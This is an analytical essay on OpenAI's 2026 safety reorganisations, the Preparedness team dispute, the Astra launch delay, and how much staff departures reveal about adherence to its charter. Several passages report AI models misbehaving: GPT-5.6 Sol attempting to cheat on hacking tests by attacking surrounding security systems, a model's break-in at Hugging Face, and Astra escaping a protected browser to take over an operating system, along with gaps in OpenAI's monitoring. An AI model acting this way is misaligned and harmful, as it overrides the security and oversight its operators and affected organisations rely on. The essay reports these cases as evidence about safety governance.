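In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and made her vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also said OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety.

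Chen's argument about an earlier role is a good one, because safety staff who first see a model when it is finished can recommend delaying it or adding safeguards but can't do much about how it learned to behave. OpenAI's experience with Astra, the model it was preparing that summer, shows why this matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident, tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes made before and during training.

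However, "long-running" means much of this work began before the merger, so the old structure allowed it too. Chen's other reason is also less reassuring, because he took the faster pace as given and reorganised safety to keep up with it, whereas OpenAI said in its charter that it was worried about a race without time for adequate precautions.

The new structure also makes Glaese responsible both for helping research move quickly and for saying when it is moving too quickly, and these duties can conflict. She knows the safety work well from leading alignment, but critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside a research organisation has less leverage to block a product than one that reports separately. Chen could reply that a separate team also has little leverage if the company ignores it until launch day.

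OpenAI had also given closer cooperation as the reason for an earlier reorganisation, saying in 2024 that it had rearranged its research, safety and policy teams "to strengthen collaboration". A company growing this fast may have to keep reorganising, or the earlier change may not have worked.

Gizmodo found no direct evidence that Heidecke left because OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by publishing how many people work on safety and how much computing power they have. Without those figures, outsiders can see that safety work moved but can't check whether it also shrank.

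### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas of its work, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

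OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the original story, apologised. Its article *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) says the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web added the denial to its article but left the original text in place, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

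The two accounts agree that specialists lead the work on each kind of risk and that Scandinaro isn't in charge of them all. They disagree over whether specialists who report directly to the head of safety, with no Preparedness chief in between, still form a team. "Disbanded" is misleading if the same people are still working together on the same problems. But in its denial, OpenAI doesn't address the more important change, the loss of a senior person whose whole job was to look at catastrophic risks together. Jain can do that, but she also runs the rest of safety.

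There are reasons to prefer the new arrangement. The Next Web notes that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with engineers may get problems fixed sooner. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. On the available evidence, the claim that OpenAI moved this work rather than cutting it is probably true of the staff, but less clearly true of the team's authority, since a team with its own head can usually draw more attention to its concerns than several specialists can.

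### The departures of Achiam and Bakalar

Joshua Achiam spent a few months as chief futurist after OpenAI closed his Mission Alignment team. When he resigned in July, he said it had become possible to pursue the mission "from outside the walls of a frontier lab".

Achiam's statement fits the charter, in which OpenAI says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. He had testified for OpenAI earlier in the year, so there is little reason to count him among its critics. But even if people can pursue the mission from outside, the company may still need someone inside to do his old job. OpenAI closed the team responsible for promoting its mission, and then Achiam, who had led that team, left.

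Chloé Bakalar's departure is harder to interpret. She joined as head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. She declined to comment to the Financial Times, so anyone who cites her departure as evidence for or against OpenAI is guessing at her reasons. The Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with her role, who said that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement.

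OpenAI replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team". Bakalar had said something similar at a conference: "There should never just be one person who serves as the moral centre". That supports OpenAI's view that many people should share the work, but she was describing a company that had an ethicist and needed more people to take an interest. It would be odd to read her remark as an argument for having no dedicated ethicist.

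### Who can delay a launch

The people who assess a model's risks do not have the final say on whether OpenAI releases it, and they did not have it before the merger either. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can halt a release.

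The safety teams had no formal veto to lose in the merger, but the merger may have changed the information and advice that reach the people who do have one. A committee of part-time directors can't examine a model itself. It depends on staff who understand the tests and are willing to say that a model isn't ready, even when their own manager is also responsible for getting research done quickly. The advisory group also lost experience in July 2026, when Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading it in April 2025, left OpenAI.

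OpenAI delayed Astra within weeks of the merger and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which is the best evidence that the new structure can still stop a launch. But both warnings were hard to ignore, because one model appeared to have reached a published danger threshold and the other had failed safety tests. An independent safety team would matter most when the results are ambiguous and someone has to argue for waiting. OpenAI has published little about such cases, and it has not said who made the decision in August.

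### The delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

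OpenAI was already slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. By then the company required stronger isolation for risky work and had expanded its monitoring. Staff were expected to pause the work if monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

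OpenAI says these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. (This is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised Superalignment in 2023.) A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have been reluctant to take such measures while Anthropic was competing for the same customers.

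On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. In tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards were good enough for a release, but decided to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the disallowed requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

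There are several reasons not to give OpenAI too much credit:

- Its framework already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so it was following its own rule. Even so, companies do break expensive rules, and OpenAI kept this one.
- The wider slowdown came after a failure. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools, and the company learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported.
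- Outside pressure was growing. House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents, which gave OpenAI a reason to look careful as well as to be careful.

Some experts also asked whether OpenAI had applied the threshold too late. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) in July that if the Hugging Face break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. One route to Critical is exploiting flaws in "many" critical systems, which is not the same as breaking into one company. The break-in looks more like the other route, a new attack on a well-protected target carried out from a general goal, but someone has to decide whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether the attack was new. The definition therefore leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide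 when its strictest rules apply.

The delay is nevertheless the best evidence of commitment in this history. Holding back a model until precautions are ready serves the charter's principle of long-term safety. The evidence is stronger because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development before it was certain of the model's abilities, when waiting for proof would have been easier. A delay of several weeks can't show what the company would do if safety required a year, but it shows that OpenAI hasn't simply abandoned the principle.

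### Signatures, hiring and grants

OpenAI's defenders can also point to the 394 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter about the speed of AI development. Their signatures are evidence that not everyone who worried about safety had left. However, the company did not sign the letter, so it is evidence of what those employees believe and only indirectly of what OpenAI does. Some may have signed because they doubted that their employer would slow down without outside help.

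OpenAI has also kept hiring for safety. It recruited Scandinaro from a rival with a strong reputation in the field, and in April it launched a fellowship for outside researchers doing independent safety work. Paul Christiano returned in September as a director of the Foundation. These examples show that OpenAI can still attract people who take the risks seriously. But Scandinaro led Preparedness for only about five months, and a fellowship for outsiders doesn't replace permanent staff who know the company's unreleased models. To show that safety work was growing, OpenAI would have to compare hiring with departures, and safety research with the rest of its research.

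The Foundation's money is weaker evidence on this point. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation pledged $25 billion for work on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. If it spends the money well, that would help spread AI's benefits, as the charter promises. But so far this is only a pledge, and even very generous grants would not show whether the company trains its models carefully. The restructuring also left the Foundation in control of the company, and it can't exercise that control by making grants.

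### Whether the refocus is a return to the mission

Weil, Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan, who ran technology for business applications, announced on the same day in April 2026 that they were leaving. OpenAI was shutting down Sora and folding OpenAI for Science into other groups. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* describes the closures as an end to "side quests", the term Altman used when he told staff to focus on the core business.

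Closing Sora is easy to defend under the charter. OpenAI promised to lead in areas directly aligned with its mission and expertise, and an app for making short videos was hardly essential to safe AGI. The people and chips it used could do more good elsewhere. Peebles's departure is then a natural result of OpenAI getting its priorities right, whatever he thought of the decision.

OpenAI for Science was less obviously a distraction. Scientific discovery is one of the main ways AGI might benefit everyone, so this project was arguably closer to the mission than much of what OpenAI kept. The company told Quartz (2026) that it was moving the work into its model, product and infrastructure groups. Prism, the unit's research tool, was to join the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If scientists still get better tools, the mission has lost little, but the example shows that "side quest" can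 mean a project with less commercial value rather than less value to humanity.

OpenAI's choice of focus is also a problem for this argument. Altman told staff to focus on the core ChatGPT business, and the company was putting more effort into selling to other businesses. By August its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, with more coming from business customers than from ChatGPT. This could serve the charter indirectly, since OpenAI said in 2018 that it would need substantial resources, and it was expecting large losses in 2026. But earning money for the mission is not the same as returning to it, and a company that cared only about profit would probably have closed Sora too.

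OpenAI is also still pursuing projects outside its core business. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, which draws on an interview with TIME, these include custom chips, large data centres, consumer devices, humanoid robots and possibly brain-computer interfaces. Chips and data centres are clearly useful for building AGI. But if a video app was a side quest, it is harder to see why a household device is part of the mission, unless the difference is that OpenAI expects the device to make money.

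Altman told TIME he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system it would call AGI. That strengthens the case for concentration, because a company that close to its goal has good reason to drop distractions. But building AGI is only a means in the charter, and devoting more people and chips to it would move OpenAI toward technical leadership without necessarily making the result safer or its benefits more widely shared. The refocus would count as a return to the whole charter only if OpenAI put some of what it saved into safety research, and it has not said whether it did.

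## How much a resignation can tell an outsider

Critics and defenders of OpenAI mostly agree on who left and when. They disagree about how likely those departures would have been if the company were keeping to its charter. For an outsider, the fact that a safety leader quit is by itself evidence that OpenAI has moved away from its charter only if such a resignation is more likely at a company that has moved away than at one that hasn't.

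### What one resignation is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief when new evidence comes in. It multiplies how likely each explanation seemed beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose there are 100 companies like OpenAI. Twenty are starting to follow their charters more closely, 40 aren't changing and 40 are starting to follow them less closely. The safety leader then quits at some of them. These numbers are illustrative.

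| Direction | Companies | Chance that the safety leader quits | Companies where the leader quits | Share of those companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the charter | 20 | 20% | 4 | 10% |
| No change | 40 | 30% | 12 | 30% |
| Away from the charter | 40 | 60% | 24 | 60% |

The safety leader quits at 40 companies, and 24 of those are moving away. An outsider who learns of a resignation should therefore put the probability that the company is moving away at 60 percent, up from 40 percent. That is a meaningful increase, but it leaves a 40 percent chance that the company isn't moving away.

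How much a resignation tells an outsider depends on how often safety leaders would quit anyway. A defender of OpenAI might think that rivals want these people so badly that half of them would leave even a company that kept every promise, compared with 60 percent at a company that was moving away from its charter. On those figures, a resignation raises the probability that OpenAI is moving away from its charter only from 40 to 44 percent. Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same resignation and still disagree, because they have different views of how often safety leaders normally leave.

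### Why five resignations can count as one

If five safety leaders quit and the outsider treats their decisions as independent, the probability of "away" rises to about 97 percent. That figure is wrong if one quarrel caused all five resignations. Suppose the quarrel was as likely as one resignation in the table, and all five people were certain to leave once it happened. Then the outsider has learned of only one event, and the probability is still 60 percent. Two unrelated quarrels would raise it to about 77 percent.

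OpenAI's departures fall between these extremes. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left together to start a new project, so their departures are close to a single event. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that the safety researchers who left in 2024 had given up individually. But they had all lived through the same boardroom crisis, and several had lost the same team leaders, so their decisions weren't fully independent.

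### How many people would leave anyway

A count of departures means little without the size of the staff and the normal rate of leaving. Suppose a company has 100 senior staff, each with a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year. On average 15 will leave, but chance alone could easily make the number anything from 8 to 22 (the standard deviation is about 3.6). A journalist could therefore list 20 names in one year even if nothing at the company had changed. The number would vary even more if people tended to leave in groups.

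In the best-known count of 2026, news outlets had listed fourteen senior departures from OpenAI by late August. That number could be high or low, because the lists don't include how many senior people OpenAI employs. If 15 percent of senior staff left each year, a company with 100 senior staff would have lost about ten by late August, and one with 200 would have lost about 19.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, measured turnover at AI companies by calculating how many new employees were still with each one after two years. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The newest data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that followed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*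 (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's results in August.

| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly loss this implies | Hires per leaver in research and engineering | Yearly growth of that staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | About 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | About 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
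| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

By SignalFire's measure, OpenAI kept a smaller share of its new employees than Anthropic or DeepMind but a slightly larger share than Meta, so its retention looked ordinary for a large technology company. Turnover at such companies can be lower than OpenAI's, though. SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition at twelve of them at about 9 percent for engineers and 13 percent for sales and design staff. Those figures also include longer-serving employees, who may be less likely to leave than recent hires.

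Zeki's ratios are harder to interpret, because a company that hires fast will have many hires per leaver even if many people leave. If OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew in 2025 at their average rate since 2022, 5.7 hires per leaver implies about 14 percent of them left that year. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for Anthropic, so rapid growth doesn't explain the whole gap between the two companies.

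If few people leave Anthropic, that may be partly because many of its staff are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If he is right, half its staff have had less than nine months to become disillusioned. OpenAI's staff are also hard to recruit. In August 2026 the recruiting firm Christian & Timbers ranked them the second hardest to poach among American technology companies, behind Anthropic's, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

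SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This strongly suggests that engineers preferred Anthropic, but they may have preferred it for its pay, prospects or products as well as its principles. SignalFire said that some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was the "hot new startup".

None of these figures separates safety staff from everyone else, and Zeki leaves out managers and executives, who account for many of the departures in the news. The only figure for safety staff is Kokotajlo's rough count from 2024, that 14 of about 30 people working on AGI safety left within months. At OpenAI's general rate of 18 percent, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a whole year, and 14 is about four standard deviations above that. Even if Kokotajlo's count was off by several people, ordinary turnover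 is a poor explanation for these departures. Something specific drove them out, but the number alone can't show whether it was a move away from the charter, the boardroom crisis or the loss of their leaders.

### Money, rival offers and publicity

Equity can keep unhappy people in their jobs and also let contented people leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet, so outsiders heard fewer complaints than there were. Share sales have since made it easier for staff without a grievance to leave. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. But OpenAI's plan to list its shares gives employees who still hold stock a reason to stay until they can sell it, and to avoid saying anything that would lower its price.

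A departure is more informative when the person chose to give up money by leaving. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026) quotes Kevin McCormick, the founder of an AI startup, who called the executive departures of August 2026 a huge danger sign. He reasoned that Denise Dresser, who left after less than a year as chief revenue officer, had probably given up a generous pay package. His argument would be good if she had resigned in protest, but it would fail if OpenAI had pushed her out, as an unnamed source suggested. Some investors regarded the upheaval as part of OpenAI's fast-paced culture.

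Rival offers cause departures that have little to do with principles. In January 2026 three founding members of Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, went back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest several likely reasons, including higher pay, more computing power and shares that might be easier to sell soon. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the moves had "more to do with money than otherwise". The two companies gave conflicting accounts of how one of the three, Barret Zoph, left. It would be odd to treat these returns as proof that OpenAI had moved back toward its charter, and departures from OpenAI to richer or faster-growing rivals deserve the same caution.

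Google DeepMind, which never adopted OpenAI's charter, has also lost prominent researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rival offers, falling morale and frustration over Google's position in the race. A former engineer complained that people who thought they were joining a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products, which is similar to Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" at OpenAI. A laboratory that turns into a product company will probably lose researchers whatever it has promised. This weakens the case that OpenAI is unusual, but it doesn't clear OpenAI, because competition could push every laboratory away from its principles at once.

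Publicity also skews what outsiders see, because a post about an ordinary week at OpenAI would not have drawn millions of readers. On 22 November 2026 an anonymous user of the social network X wrote that friends at OpenAI were describing a terrible mood and perhaps the worst week in the company's history. The post had 3.21 million views four days later, when *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presented it alongside the departures of two researchers as a sign of trouble. The only reason one of the two had given for leaving was that he wanted to explore new directions.

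### The people who stay

Outsiders who count only resignations also ignore the evidence from safety leaders who stay. In the illustrative table, a leader stays at 80 percent of the companies moving toward their charters but at only 40 percent of those moving away. Suppose five of a company's ten safety leaders quit and five stay, each deciding separately. An outsider who hears only about the five who quit will put the probability that the company is moving away from its charter at 97 percent, but counting all ten lowers it to about 63 percent.

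Staying at the company is weaker evidence that an employee supports its direction if they have unrelated reasons to stay, such as unsold shares, a visa or loyalty to colleagues. Some may also be staying because they think things are going badly and want to help. Silence from current employees is therefore weak evidence that they are satisfied, though it is stronger when they could easily get another job.

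### When people leave and when they protest

The economist Albert Hirschman asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit shows the organisation that something is wrong, but voice is more informative because people who complain usually explain why. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first.

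Hirschman argued that the easier it is to leave, the less likely people are to complain. He gave the example of a declining state school. The parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have noticed its failings and pressed for improvement. The parents who remain either are less likely to notice or have nowhere else to go, so the school keeps getting worse with less criticism than before.

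Safety researchers at OpenAI are in a similar position to those parents. They notice problems early, and rivals, research groups and governments all want to hire them. Hirschman's theory therefore predicts that they will leave sooner than people with fewer choices, and that OpenAI will hear less internal criticism as a result. So a resignation by someone with several job offers needn't mean things were very bad. It tells an outsider more when the person tried to change the company first and gave up, as Leike did.

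The theory needs some adjustment for employees. A customer who complains risks very little, but a manager can treat an employee's complaint as disloyalty, so even loyal staff may say nothing. OpenAI employees still use voice. Nearly 400 signed a petition about the pace of AI development in July 2026, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at frontier AI companies. But the dismissals of three safety researchers that autumn may have made speaking up look riskier. If so, more resignations could follow even if OpenAI's safety work stayed the same, because employees who are afraid to complain can only respond by leaving.

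Exit can also encourage voice. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that the growing number of people leaving East Germany in 1989 led those who wanted to stay to demonstrate for change. OpenAI rewrote its exit agreements only after departing employees and a journalist drew attention to them, and the people still at the company benefited.

### Signs of change and causes of change

A departure can be a sign that a company has changed, but it can also change the company. The Superalignment team, for example, reportedly found it harder to get computing power after it lost Ilya Sutskever's influence, whatever his reasons for leaving. The departures of 2020 had a larger effect because they led to the founding of Anthropic, whose rivalry with OpenAI now makes OpenAI's fear of a race so pressing.

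Research on company directors shows how to tell surprising departures from expected ones. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied what happened after independent directors left company boards. They considered published explanations for departures biased, so they predicted how long each director would normally serve, using the records of 16,497 directors at 2,282 firms (as summarised by the CFA Institute, 2017). They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying was more than 75 percent.

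After directors left unexpectedly, firms had worse stock returns and operating results, and were more likely to restate their earnings or face shareholder lawsuits. The directors may have seen trouble coming, or losing them may have caused it. To distinguish between these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who had died. A death removes a director for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects, so if losing a director caused the damage, firms should suffer after deaths as well. The evidence fitted better with directors leaving because they expected trouble.

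The study is good evidence that well-informed people sometimes leave before outsiders learn of a problem. It doesn't apply directly to OpenAI, because it measured financial trouble and lawsuits, not broken promises about safety, and it covered directors rather than staff. But outsiders can still copy its method. They should ask which departures would have been hard to predict from someone's age, health, pay and length of service, and give little weight to the reasons in a farewell message.

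The distinction also matters when a departure has an innocent explanation. A head of safety's resignation because of illness would not be a sign that the company had changed direction, but it could still weaken safety work if nobody equally capable took over. Critics of OpenAI can fairly worry about such a loss without treating it as evidence of wrongdoing.

### What outsiders made of the departures of 2020

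*Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (2020), a discussion on LessWrong, shows how outsiders interpreted his departure at the time. LessWrong is an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. One commenter wrote that Amodei's departure, along with those of Chris Olah and Jack Clark, "makes me update towards OpenAI having more of a negative impact". The commenter was most uncertain about what would happen to Paul Christiano and his alignment team. Another participant reported that Christiano had left too. The first commenter wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI, and learned that Leike had recently joined to lead it.

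The first commenter now seems to have been right to worry. The New Yorker's later account of Amodei's notes supports the idea that he left over distrust and broken promises as well as a preference for research over products. Leike himself resigned in 2024 with a similar complaint about priorities. About four years after the original discussion, someone who returned to it estimated that 90 percent of the people it mentioned were working for Anthropic.

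But in hindsight the judgement looks better supported than it was at the time. In early 2021 the public explanation was friendly, and Leike's arrival was a good reason to think OpenAI still took alignment seriously. He then led that work for more than three years. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that alignment research at OpenAI was finished would have been wrong for most of that time.

The discussion names about a dozen people who left, most of whom joined the same new company. Treating each departure as independent evidence would have produced near certainty from what was largely one split. The commenter did very well to say in advance what further news would matter, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient fact later. Naming something OpenAI might do, such as cutting its alignment research, would have been even better, because another resignation could easily have come from the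 same quarrel.

The harm to the world is harder to judge because the departures also had effects outside OpenAI. Staff who left for Anthropic took their skills with them, so safety work there may have gained what OpenAI lost. They also helped create a second leading competitor.

### Which departures tell the most

The table ranks kinds of departure from the most to the least informative about whether OpenAI has moved away from its charter.

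| Kind of departure | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who ran the work names a specific failure, and other evidence supports it | A good deal, because the claim can stand without the person's word | Leike on resources for Superalignment |
| Someone gives up a lot of money to speak freely | That the person is sincere, though not that the criticism is right | Kokotajlo |
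| A well-placed employee criticises the company's general direction | An informed opinion, from someone who may naturally want more for their own field | David Robinson on the pace of launches |
| Far more people than usual leave one team, most without explanation | That something is wrong, but not what | The AGI safety researchers of 2024 |
| The company dismisses someone and withholds the details | More about how the company treats staff than about its direction | The three safety researchers of October 2026 |
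| Someone leaves because of illness, a new venture or a closed product | Almost nothing, since this could happen at any company | Fidji Simo, Brad Lightcap and Bill Peebles |

A departure can become more informative as more evidence comes out. Amodei's looked like a friendly move to a new venture in December 2020, but his notes from the time have since made it one of the most informative. Outsiders should therefore be slow to dismiss a polite farewell, without assuming that it always hides a quarrel.

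### Better evidence than resignations

An outsider can usually learn more about a company from the sacrifices it makes than from those its staff make. OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in 2026 is an example. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of such a delay is 60 percent at a company moving toward its charter, 30 percent at one that isn't moving and 10 percent at one moving away. An outsider who had put the chance of "away" at 60 percent after one resignation should bring it back down to about 29 percent. The drop would be smaller if almost any company would have paused after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

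Published commitments are useful because the company sets the standard before anyone knows the result, so neither its critics nor its defenders can choose a convenient one afterwards. OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment was specific enough for journalists to test. Outsiders can also easily check whether the company reports each year on progress toward its mission, as it is required to, and whether a new policy drops an earlier promise, as the 2026 principles dropped the stop-and-assist clause. Vague promises, such as a commitment to take safety seriously, are much less useful because almost any conduct is compatible with them.

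Outsiders would learn less from resignations if OpenAI published how many staff and how much computing power it devotes to safety. It could inflate those numbers by counting ordinary product testing as safety research, so outside auditors would need to check what the figures include.

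## The argument that OpenAI should stop competing and assist Anthropic

Outsiders can test one of OpenAI's published commitments without guessing why anyone resigned. In its charter, the company promised to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. In March 2026 a blogger argued in *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* that OpenAI should now keep that promise. The argument has four premises:

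1. By Altman's own statements, AGI is more likely than not within two years.
2. Rivals are ahead of OpenAI.
3. Those rivals are value-aligned and safety-conscious.
4. The stop-and-assist clause still stands.

The argument is based on OpenAI's own words, so it doesn't require anyone to trust a former employee's account. Anthropic is the obvious company to assist, since Dario Amodei pressed for the clause while he worked at OpenAI. But the second premise is weaker than it was in March, and it is in some tension with the first.

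### How close AGI is

Altman's statements about AGI have shifted a good deal. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it in so many ways. In 2026 he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it might "totally fail". That deadline falls two years after the blogger's essay, which matches the period in the charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But setting a goal doesn't show that success is more likely than not, and research is only one kind of work. A system that could replace OpenAI's researchers would not yet outperform humans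 at most economically valuable work, though it might speed up the development of one that did.

Independent forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

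This milestone is harder to reach than the charter's AGI in two ways, because AI must beat very good professionals rather than typical workers, and must do so in every such occupation rather than most. It is easier in that it leaves out physical work, which the charter may include. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's more capable models. Its members might therefore give an earlier date for AGI as the charter defines it, but that date would have to be far earlier than the one they gave for this milestone to reach 2028.

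The clause is decades from applying if the panel is right, but a rival could trigger it now if Altman is. The charter doesn't say whose forecast counts. OpenAI made the promise, so its leaders' sincere expectations seem the fairest standard. It would be unreasonable for them to tell the public that AGI is months away and then cite sceptics when asked to keep the promise. But Altman has commercial reasons to sound confident, and a system that OpenAI "would call AGI" might not meet the charter's definition.

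A bigger problem with using Altman's statements is that he was mostly predicting OpenAI's own progress, whereas the clause depends on a rival's. If he is right and OpenAI has AGI by the end of 2026, a competitor a few months behind would be close to AGI, but the clause would not apply because OpenAI would have got there first. Short timelines help the blogger's argument only if a rival is ahead.

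### Who is ahead

The blogger's March ranking put rivals in front, but such rankings go out of date quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on it, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

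Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. Anthropic had a real lead, but among released models it lasted little more than a week.

The index is an imperfect guide to who will build AGI first. It covers models that outsiders can test, and both companies also have unreleased models. Benchmarks also measure performance on set tasks better than they measure the autonomy that the charter's definition of AGI requires. Sales are an even worse guide. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI appeared to be losing ChatGPT's early lead with consumers and businesses, but a company can lose customers without falling behind in research.

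The second premise was doubtful by December on this evidence. A promise this demanding can't sensibly take effect and lapse with each product launch. A workable version of the promise would require a rival to stay ahead for some minimum period, perhaps six months, on measures that OpenAI had chosen in advance.

Near-ties also complicate the probability in the charter's example. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three laboratories are level. If they use similar methods and would all succeed within a few months of each other, each has a chance close to 60 percent and passes the charter's threshold. If each could instead succeed or fail independently of the others, each has only about a 26 percent chance, since three such chances give a 60 percent chance of at least one success. No laboratory would then pass the threshold, even though AGI is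 more likely than not within two years.

The leading AI companies have matched each other's advances so quickly that Anthropic would probably count as close to AGI whenever OpenAI did. Google probably would too, and the charter doesn't specify which of two qualifying rivals OpenAI should help. Helping Anthropic could give it a large enough lead to slow down and take precautions, but it could also frighten Google into hurrying.

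A defender of the blogger's argument can reply that the clause is meant to prevent a rushed race, whoever is ahead. That is a good reason for OpenAI to open talks with Anthropic while the two companies are level, but a weaker reason to stop competing, because a tie doesn't show that a rival will build AGI first.

### Who decides that a rival qualifies

OpenAI would judge whether Anthropic met the conditions, and the people making the decision would have a lot to lose by saying yes. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not for Private Gain. Their companies could switch to Claude, so their conflict is milder than an investor's, but they would still be voting on whether to shut down a supplier's main line of work.

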